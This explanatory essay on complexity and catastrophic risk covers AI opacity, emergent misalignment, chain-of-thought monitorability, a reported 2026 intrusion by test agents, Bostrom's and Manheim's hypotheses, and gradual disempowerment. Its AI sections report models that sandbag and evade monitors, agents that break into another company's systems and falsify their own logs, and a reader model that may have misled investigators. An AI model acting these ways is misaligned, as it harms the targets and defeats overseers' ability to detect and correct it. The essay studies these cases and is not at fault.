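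Zittrain says that the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions grows exponentially with the number of unexplained drugs. This is true if someone has to test every possible group, since twenty drugs form only 190 pairs but over a million groups of two or more. Testers have no good reason to skip any combination unless they know something about how the drugs work. For example, a harmful interaction is less likely if two drugs act on unrelated parts of the body, whereas two drugs that thin the blood are an obvious pair to test.

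There is little direct evidence yet about large groups of interacting AI systems. Darius and colleagues develop hypothetical scenarios of emergent behaviour, such as trading agents that follow each other in an electricity market, but don't claim to have observed them.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In one case, training changed AI models far more than the researchers intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned finished models, which means they trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples answered programming requests with code that had security flaws.

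Nature Asia reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code, did so more than 80 percent of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers, ones that conflicted with human values or interests, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers recommended that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

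Their controls narrowed down the cause. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes, the effect didn't appear when the examples contained secure code, or insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the apparent purpose of the code seems to matter. Researchers learned this without looking inside the model, so people can study a black box through experiments even when nobody can explain how it works.

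Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites work that produced it with examples about medicine, finance and extreme sports. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who tried to replicate it in 12 models with public weights and found it consistently in only two. The cases were concentrated among the largest models. More capable systems could therefore be more prone to the effect, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

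*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost instantly, but this depended largely on how long the answers were. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

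These results suggest that emergent misalignment appears only under certain conditions, which nobody can yet specify. The original experiment is still good evidence of opacity, because its researchers could read every example they used for fine-tuning and the effect surprised them anyway. Betley and colleagues say that many aspects remain unresolved and call for a science that can predict when such training will go wrong.

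Attempts to fix a model may also hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. The methods reduced the misbehaviour, but some of what remained appeared only after particular prompts, including harmless ones. A developer who tested the model without those prompts could wrongly conclude that the fault was gone.

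### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who looked for a pattern in the activations that goes with emergent misalignment. The basic method is to subtract a model's average activations over its aligned answers from its average over its misaligned answers. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.

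Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands. If they averaged (5, 2) for misaligned answers and (1, 2) for aligned ones, the difference would be (4, 0), so the direction would point along the first number. Researchers can then remove it while the model is running:

x′ = x − (x · d)d

Here *x* is the list of activations and *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1. In the example, (6, 3) would become (0, 3). If the model then misbehaves less, the direction probably helps cause the misbehaviour rather than just correlating with it.

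Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. This is progress, because it means the fault has a recognisable form inside the model. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a direction that influences whether a model refuses a request.

Finding the same direction in two models doesn't show how each one produces it. Two car engines can both overheat, one from a leaking radiator and the other from a broken fan. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* notes that different components might be responsible in each model, and that shared components might do different jobs. *An Emergent Mirage* is more sceptical, finding only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

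The method also requires somebody to sort the answers into aligned and misaligned first, so it can help find more cases of a problem that people already recognise but offers little help with one that nobody has thought to label.

### Reading what a model writes

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another AI system read these steps and flag any mention of cheating or sabotage. A model is monitorable to the extent that its written reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

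When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

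This is a major difference from aspirin, which can't perform differently because it is in a clinical trial.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how the monitor detects misbehaviour. If a monitor relies on written reasoning and its chance of catching misbehaviour drops from 80 to 40 percent, flags halve even if behaviour stays the same. A monitor based only on the model's actions wouldn't have this problem.

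Models can also do computation that never appears in their written reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers several times and so allows more computation between written words. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. Interpretability is an obvious candidate, but it has the gaps described above.

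### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is a rare test of how quickly people notice when AI agents do something seriously wrong. This timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
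| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to unexpected activity by agents in a test. They let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert leads staff to signs that agents had taken control of an internal system. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which AI model was responsible. |
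| 19 July | A third alert reaches OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. Before that, on 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies made the connection partly through ordinary detective work, by comparing stolen login credentials.

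Opaque weights explain little of this delay. OpenAI had alerts two weeks before the intrusion, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Like FirstEnergy in 2003, OpenAI had some of the information, but the people who could have acted on it didn't understand its significance.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, so the claim doesn't show that the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar problem. It might also work less well on a model like Astra, whose reasoning reveals less.

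### How much could investigators reconstruct?

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attacker's timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but Hugging Face couldn't tell from the record whose agents were involved.

OpenAI later invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their work can't establish why the earlier warnings failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents'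 actions and written reasoning, which they estimated covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity. They could reconstruct what the agents were trying to achieve from the transcripts, which would have been extremely difficult from the weights alone.

Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and the investigators had to estimate when individual actions took place. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

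The records were also far too long for three people to read. Many transcripts had several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, which is over thirty years of full-time work. So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked samples themselves. The agents made some mistakes that the investigators were slow to catch, and probably others that they never caught.

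The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A different company's model would have been a more independent reader, but it might have refused to help. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own computers.

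## Does continued technological development make collapse inevitable?

AI models are the latest of many technologies that people depend on without fully understanding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the risk researcher David Manheim have each asked whether a civilisation that keeps adding such technologies must eventually destroy itself. Bostrom worried about a single terrible invention, and Manheim about the combined effect of inventions that are harmless on their own.

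### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Humanity also has no way to return a ball to the urn after drawing it.

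Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would want to destroy a city whatever the punishment.

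Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve problems that require the whole world to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

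Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. People could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once someone learned enough chemistry to light the sand, the fire could spread across the planet.

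### Collapse without a black ball

Manheim argues that a civilisation could draw only white and grey balls and still collapse. A dairy farm that replaces its paper records with an online ordering service probably saves time every day. But if the service fails after the farm has given up its old system, the farmer may not know how much feed is left or what to order. Farms, factories and hospitals adopt thousands of other good inventions in the same way, and the danger comes from how much ends up depending on them.

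David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Fragility here means a tendency to suffer disproportionate harm from shocks. Its opposite is resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock, reorganise and keep essential functions going.

Manheim presents this as a fifth kind of vulnerable world, in addition to Bostrom's four. It looks much like one of those four, in which many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. A company that drops a backup supplier to save money is in much the same position as one that burns coal. But inspectors can measure how much coal a company burns, while it is hard to tell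 how much one missing backup adds to an economy's fragility.

### Three assumptions

The hypothesis rests on three assumptions about how individual systems develop, and Manheim accepts that it would fail if any of them were false:

1. New technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport.
2. Economic growth doesn't create so much spare wealth that resilience becomes easy to afford.
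3. Fragility stays hard to identify, so that some failures come as a surprise.

The assumption about efficiency needs to hold for only one critical system, so a critic would have to show that new technology favours robustness in all of them. But Manheim gives little evidence for a general trend. He mentions smartphones that companies design for replacement instead of repair, though he also says that this kind of fragility is obvious and not the worrying kind.

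He contrasts two imagined futures for wealth. In Eric Drexler's, resources grow so much faster than demand that people can easily afford spare capacity. In Robin Hanson's, simulated human minds compete so fiercely that they use up any surplus. Growth alone therefore doesn't guarantee spare capacity, since competitors may spend their gains on getting further ahead.

The assumption that fragility stays hidden may be the most open to change. If engineers could predict each failure, they could add a cheap backup for it and wouldn't need expensive protection against everything. Since Manheim wrote, AI systems have found software flaws that people missed for decades, which is some evidence against his assumption. But maintainers haven't kept up with the repairs. A tool that finds faults in code also can't discover that a hospital and its emergency supplier rely on the same warehouse unless someone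 gives it the records.

### Three preconditions

A fragile system can fail without taking civilisation with it, so Manheim adds three preconditions for collapse:

1. People can't replace the complex systems with simpler ones.
2. Failures are rare enough that systems grow far too complex to maintain or replace before one occurs.
3. Failures set each other off, or happen together because of a shared dependency.

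Manheim has good evidence that returning to older technology is difficult, and not only because people lose old skills. Older operating systems often can't run on new computers because nobody has written the necessary software, and the old computers are hard to build because their production lines are gone. In an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, Manheim (2018) imagines a network in which program A needs program B to start, while B needs A. The network runs well because engineers set it up before the two programs came to depend on each other, but restarting it after a shutdown would require an older version of the software. Engineers could post copies to each site, but only if the post and the phones worked without the network. Manheim says it isn't obvious to him that today's international network is different.

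Good evidence also shows that firms share dependencies. In one study that Manheim cites, 12 to 13 percent of direct suppliers to consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms relied on the same suppliers one level further back. The carmakers' shared pigment factory was an unusually visible case. Even firms that buy from different suppliers can fail together if those suppliers use the same method, as processor makers did before Spectre.

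But Manheim's argument depends on these links continuing to grow. He accepts that if failures are independent, a single system will probably fail before it becomes hopelessly complex, and several systems are extremely unlikely to fail at once. A figure of 12 or 13 percent from a single point in time can't show whether the share is rising.

Collapse also need not lead to extinction. In the 2018 draft, Manheim finds it implausible that even a near-complete loss of food supplies would kill every self-sufficient group, but he worries that a gradual collapse would leave hungry, well-armed survivors who would find these groups and take what they had. That could happen, but it depends mainly on how people behave in a famine. Technological complexity adds little to the argument except that it makes remote groups easier to reach.

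### Why companies buy too little resilience

Manheim's economic argument is that resilience is a public good, like clean air. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, but its failure may cost other people far more. Suppose a payments company worth £100 million has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that would destroy it and cost its customers £2 billion. A backup that prevented this would cost £5 million a year. The company's own expected loss is only £1 million a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the backup. For society as a whole, the expected loss is £21 million a year, so the backup would be well worth its cost.

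This is a strong argument that companies left to themselves will invest too little in resilience. It doesn't follow that they will invest less each year, or that the shortfall will grow. Governments can also make companies pay for safety, as aviation regulators do.

He also argues that fixing small failures may make the eventual large one worse. Companies do have some reason to prevent failures, so they fix the small ones, but small failures are what prompt people to look for weaknesses and simplify their systems. The 2018 draft calls the resulting build-up a "complexity overhang".

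Suppose a network gains ten connections a year, and its engineers simplify it only after it fails. If it fails every five years, about 50 new connections have built up each time. If better maintenance makes failures ten times rarer, about 500 have built up. Whether society gains depends on how the damage grows:

- If damage is proportional to the number of connections, each failure is ten times worse, and the average damage per year stays the same.
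- If damage grows with the square of that number, each failure is 100 times worse, and the average damage per year is ten times higher.
- If damage grows more slowly than the number of connections, better maintenance reduces the average.

Even in the proportional case, one huge failure that people can't recover from could be worse than ten small ones. So the paradox is possible, but Manheim has no measurements to show that real systems behave this way. The paradox also depends on engineers waiting for a failure before they simplify anything. They can also learn from near-misses and inspections, though a company under pressure may ignore both.

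### Ecosystems and engineered systems

Manheim argues that we shouldn't expect technology to become resilient by itself, as nature seems to. Following the ecologist C. S. Holling, Manheim attributes the resilience of ecosystems to diversity. Many species can do the same job in different ways, so if a disease kills one kind of bee, other insects may pollinate the same plants. Engineers, by contrast, usually rely on one system with a nearly identical backup, which can inherit the main system's fault, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. Programmers learn to remove this kind of diversity by replacing two parts of a program that do the same thing with one shared part. The shared part is easier to maintain and probably has fewer bugs, but any bug that remains affects everything that uses it.

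Competition between firms could provide some of the missing diversity. Manheim doubts it will, because global markets are consolidating and large firms often work together. The banks of 2007 were large and complex, and the links between them spread the financial crisis.

The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle have argued that organisms, ecosystems and advanced technology can all withstand the shocks that evolution or engineers prepared them for, but are extremely sensitive to others. They called this "highly optimized tolerance". An ecosystem with many pollinators might depend on a single predator to control its grazing animals. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) makes a similar point about organisms, which may cope well with a changing environment but die from a microscopic pathogen.

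### The optimised forest

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle use a simple model of a forest to explain how this happens. Trees grow on a square grid, and a spark that lands on a tree burns it and every tree connected to it. The forester wants as many trees as possible left standing, so planting more trees helps only until they join into clusters large enough to burn together. A good design leaves narrow firebreaks and puts most of them where sparks are likely.

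A forest of 100 hectares with room for one firebreak shows the trade-off. Suppose 90 percent of sparks land in one corner of 10 hectares. The best design cuts off that corner, and the average fire then burns

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 hectares

If the forester had cut the forest into equal halves, every fire would burn 50 hectares, so the optimised design is far better. But suppose the weather changes and sparks land evenly everywhere. The optimised forest now loses

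0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 82 hectares

on average, while the forest in halves still loses 50. The design that gave the best protection against the expected sparks gives worse protection against the new ones. Carlson and Doyle found that small flaws also matter in an optimised forest, because a single tree growing in a firebreak can let the fire through.

The internet is one of their examples of a real system like this, and *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2025), an essay on the social risks of AI, quotes their account of it. The internet's rules for passing data hide many kinds of equipment behind a simple interface. The network easily survives heavy traffic and broken lines but is very sensitive to bugs in the software that provides the interface.

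The worst fires don't have to be as bad as they are in the model. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) modelled a forester who wants to avoid very large losses, rather than one who only wants the highest average yield. In a simulated forest of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with fairly strong risk aversion and to 0.888 with stronger aversion, but large fires became much rarer and the forest never burned down completely. Newman and his colleagues suspected, but didn't demonstrate, that such a forest would also cope better with unexpected sparks and faulty firebreaks.

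This caution reduced the yield by less than 2 percent, though the loss could be larger in other models, according to the paper. If real systems are similar, a society could avoid ruin by giving up little output, which counts against the claim that collapse is inevitable. The public-goods argument gives a reason to doubt that it would, because the people who design safeguards often don't bear the losses that a failure causes elsewhere.

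The model is weak evidence about real disasters. Carlson and Doyle say it is at best remotely connected with forest management. In Newman and colleagues' solution, fires above a given size are about 32 times as common as fires above ten times that size, but in real forests they are only about three times as common. *Re-inventing Willis* argues that a later version of the theory produces its characteristic pattern of failure sizes only by assuming similar patterns in its inputs. The trade-off in the two-patch forest doesn't depend on that pattern, but it applies at one moment, for a fixed number of firebreaks, so it doesn't show that forests or economies become more fragile over time.

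### What would make collapse certain?

The formula for a system that stops when any part stops also gives the chance of collapse over many years, with each year's risk in place of each part's. Collapse is certain in the long run if the yearly chances add up to infinity, and it isn't certain if they add up to a finite number and none of them is 100 percent. Suppose the risk in each year of the first century is 0.1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration:

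| Yearly risk in later centuries | Within 500 years | Within 1,000 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every century | 96% | over 99.9% | Certain |
| Stays at 0.1% | 39% | 63% | Certain |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first level | 20% | 25% | Certain |
| Halves every century | 18% | 18% | 18% |

As with Perrow's accidents, a constant risk makes collapse certain eventually, even if fragility doesn't grow. A falling risk also makes collapse certain if it falls too slowly, though in the third row the chance of collapse would take over a million years to reach 63 percent, compared with 1,000 years under a constant risk. If the risk halves every century, most of the danger comes in the first few centuries, and civilisation has about an 82 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

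The important question is therefore how the yearly risk of collapse changes over time. Manheim hypothesizes that it rises, because he expects fragility to grow until collapse is almost certain. A long period without collapse wouldn't refute his hypothesis, since he also expects failures to be rare while complexity builds up.

### Is the risk rising or falling?

Manheim gives a counterexample to the trend towards fragility. In distributed computing, many machines share a job and others take over when one breaks, which he concedes arguably increases both efficiency and robustness. He replies that engineers also limit spending on backups, so they pay only for protection against the faults they expect. The AWS outage of October 2025 fits this argument well. Surviving most faults is still a real gain, and the yearly risk would rise only if unexpected faults became more dangerous faster than expected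 ones became harmless.

Some economists expect growth to lower the risk eventually. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk first rises as technology develops and then falls. They reason that an extra holiday matters less to people who already have several, so a society gives up more consumption to stay alive as it gets richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a pivot to safety and describes such models as consistent with the data.

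Faster development could then be safer, because society would spend less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the total risk is 18 percent over 200 years but only 9.5 percent over 100 years. A stagnant society would also keep running the risks it already has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version of their paper that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

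*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by contrast, includes models in which continued growth eventually makes extinction certain. In one, the yearly risk of extinction rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so if consumption grows at a constant rate, the risk rises by the same amount each year. If the risk started at zero and rose by a thousandth of a percentage point a year, extinction would become more likely than not after about 370 years. In another model, the risk rises with consumption but never exceeds a fixed limit. Extinction is still certain in the long run if consumption keeps growing, because the yearly risk never falls.

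All these models assume a relationship between growth and risk and derive its consequences, so they aren't evidence about which relationship is real, but they do help locate the disagreement. The Kuznets curve requires somebody who can see the risk and pay for safety on everyone's behalf. Manheim argues that the risk is hard to see and that each company pays only for its own share. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) take an intermediate position, allowing that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough. They had in mind a society that won't pay for safety, but a society that doesn't know which safety measures to buy would have a similar problem.

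The evidence so far doesn't show whether the risk of collapse is rising or falling. There are good reasons to think that some shocks could now spread further than they once did, because many systems share suppliers or run on a few dominant operating systems, and some methods have been lost. But people also seem to handle familiar failures better, since airliners are safer and services recover quickly from outages. These facts don't measure the yearly chance of a collapse, which has never happened to a global technological civilisation. Tainter's account of earlier collapses doesn't provide an estimate either, because it is more about the resources complexity requires than about hidden dependencies.

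A weaker claim is easier to defend. EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes a version in which collapse isn't inevitable but might deserve as much concern as extinction, because rebuilding could be very difficult and each further collapse could make recovery harder. This version requires only that fragility stay high enough for long enough, not that it grow forever.

### Different dangers, different remedies

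Bostrom and Manheim agree on some remedies, but the most controversial of Bostrom's would do little about fragility:

| Response | Against a black ball, according to Bostrom | Against fragility, according to Manheim |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict technology | Stopping everything is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but delaying dangerous work can help | Plausibly helps a lot |
| Make people's motives less diverse | Helps in some cases, but is hard to do | Doesn't help |
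| Preventive policing | Needed if individuals could cause mass destruction | Doesn't help |
| Global governance | Needed if states have reasons to cause or allow devastation | Plausibly helps a lot |
| Choose research more carefully | Develop protective technologies before dangerous ones | Invest in technologies that add resilience, and consider how others could fail |

Policing and changes in motives don't help against fragility because a disaster can happen without anyone wanting it. The dairy farmer and the people who run the ordering service are all trying to do their jobs well.

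Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch for suspicious activity. He estimates it would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He doesn't recommend building it and recognises that it could help a tyrant stay in power. He also warns that a world government could become a "single point of failure" for political progress. Manheim's argument suggests a similar technical risk. If every country relied on one surveillance system to prevent mass murder, a faulty update could leave the whole world unprotected at once.

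Manheim's proposals are modest. He wants funders to think more about how a new technology could fail and what would fail with it, and people to look for fragility and reduce it where that takes few resources. These steps would be worth taking even if the yearly risk were falling, so the case for them doesn't depend on collapse being inevitable. Justifying Bostrom's global surveillance would take much better evidence, because it would do so much harm if the urn turned out to contain no black ball.

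Funders can't do much about companies' incentives, however. Nielsen thinks the market undersupplies safety and suggests redesigning it so that people profit from protective technology. He mentions several tools, including a tax on technologies that harm others, similar to a carbon tax. Such a tax would be harder to set for fragility than for carbon, because authorities would have to estimate how much each shared supplier or missing backup adds to the danger.

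## Where does complexity stand among the causes of existential risk?

Authorities setting such a tax would also have to decide how much fragility matters compared with nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, for example. Researchers disagree about how to compare them. Some rank specific hazards and count complexity only for the risk it adds to each. Others think much of the danger comes from how the world's economies, infrastructure and governments are connected. Some who write about AI expect people to lose control of these systems so slowly that no single event would stand out as the cause.

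### Ord's ranking of hazards

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of these hazards will cause an existential catastrophe within a century:

| Hazard | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
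| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord's table of risk estimates has no row for complexity. A collapse that began with a hidden fault in shared software would presumably count as unforeseen. Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on his book, finds even that margin surprisingly precise. Complexity could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all without contradicting his ranking.

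Complexity can also be a risk factor that makes the listed hazards worse, and its importance then depends on which hazards it affects. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord illustrates this with climate change. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, which would make natural pandemics ten times as dangerous. Because the risk from natural pandemics starts at 1 in 10,000, warming would add less than 1 in 20,000 to the total risk. If ordinary climate change instead strained governments enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add about 1.3 percentage points, several times the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change itself and other environmental damage. Ord offers these numbers only as a sketch, and his overall guess for climate change as a risk factor is lower, between 0.1 and 1 percent.

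The same reasoning applies to complexity. If hidden dependencies made it slightly harder to contain an engineered virus, or to notice that an AI system was misbehaving, complexity could contribute more risk than nuclear war without starting a disaster itself.

Schneier argues in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (2022) that complexity also helps attackers, by making attack easier and defence harder, and that technology lets a small group do ever more damage. He thinks that once such a group can destroy humanity, sooner or later one will. A reader replied that many people work hard to prevent such disasters and get no publicity when they succeed, as with the year 2000 computer date problem. Schneier's claim, like the argument that accidents are inevitable, holds only if the chance of disaster stays high enough for long enough.

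### The system as a source of danger

Arnscheidt and colleagues object that lists of "existential risks" confuse hazards with risk. They would rather say that humanity faces one global catastrophic risk to which many things contribute. Their framework divides the contributions into four parts:

1. **Hazards** start the harm. Some come from outside, like asteroids, but people create many of the worst ones because they profit from doing so. Just 78 companies and states, for example, account for more than 70 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions to date.
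2. **Vulnerability** determines how much harm a given hazard does.
3. **Amplification** is the process by which the initial harm grows. When food prices jump, some countries restrict exports to protect their own people, which usually pushes prices up further.
4. **Latent risk** is a danger that people create now but that becomes active only under certain conditions. If countries cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, it would warm very quickly if they suddenly stopped.

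Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the world as a ball resting in a valley. The ball rolls back after a small shock, but a big enough shock pushes it over a ridge, and it then rolls on its own towards a much worse state. Vulnerability can mean that the ridge is low, that the slope beyond it is steep, or that the next valley is terrible.

Complexity can contribute to every part of the framework except exogenous hazards such as asteroids. Losing older methods is mainly a latent risk, because it does no harm until the newer ones fail.

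The framework draws on the idea of "synchronous failure", which Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues proposed in 2015. They argued that human activity is becoming larger in scale, more interconnected and less diverse, and that these trends favour three processes. In a "long fuse big bang", pressure builds slowly until something releases it suddenly, as when years of bad lending end in a bank run. "Simultaneous stresses" are pressures that a society could handle separately but not together, such as a poor harvest and expensive fuel. In a "ramifying cascade", a failure spreads along the links between systems. Homer-Dixon and his colleagues used the financial, energy and food crises of 2008 and 2009 as examples.

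"Polycrisis" is a related term for crises that make each other worse. Michael Lawrence and colleagues defined a global polycrisis in 2024 as the causal entanglement of global crises in ways that significantly degrade humanity's prospects. They distinguish slow stresses, which make a system less stable, from triggers, which can push it into crisis. For example, a power company creates a stress when it stops keeping spare transformers, and a solar storm could be the trigger.

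A polycrisis doesn't have to be an existential catastrophe. The EA Forum entry on fragile worlds notes that an earlier version of the definition required crises in at least three systems and damage that was "irreversible and catastrophic". The published version requires much less. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that research of this kind has mostly studied disasters smaller than a global catastrophe and has included little on nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI. This research gives good reasons to expect crises to spread, but weak evidence that they could kill a tenth of humanity.

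### Slow loss of control to AI

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied similar ideas to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A "decisive" catastrophe happens abruptly, for instance when a superintelligent system seizes power. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic disruption, gradually weaken society. Eventually a shock that a healthier society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

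In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any such shock. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them do so. This could happen without a malicious AI, because each company or government may choose the cheaper and more capable worker.

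A loss of understanding would make the process harder to stop. Suppose AI systems run a country's tax office so well that it stops training tax inspectors. If the systems start to favour the companies that supply them, voters may not notice, and officials who did notice would have nobody trained to take over. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call the general problem enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves.

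Dependence doesn't always mean losing control, though. Hardly any passengers can fly an airliner, but their governments can still ground an airline. That works because some inspectors understand aircraft, so the number of people who must keep a skill may be small. A slow process also gives people longer to object than a sudden takeover would. They might still fail to act if each step brings an obvious benefit and the loss becomes clear only after many steps. The studies that found people lose skills when they use AI were small and short, so they can't show what a whole society would forget over decades.

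Hazard rankings can also include slow change. Ord mentions a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", but according to the commentary on his estimates, it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 figure for AI covers it.

### Why specific hazards get more attention

An asteroid hitting the Earth is easy to picture. Astronomers can count asteroids, calculate their orbits and tell a funder how many dangerous ones they have found. But someone who persuades hospitals to use different suppliers can't point to the disaster that would otherwise have happened.

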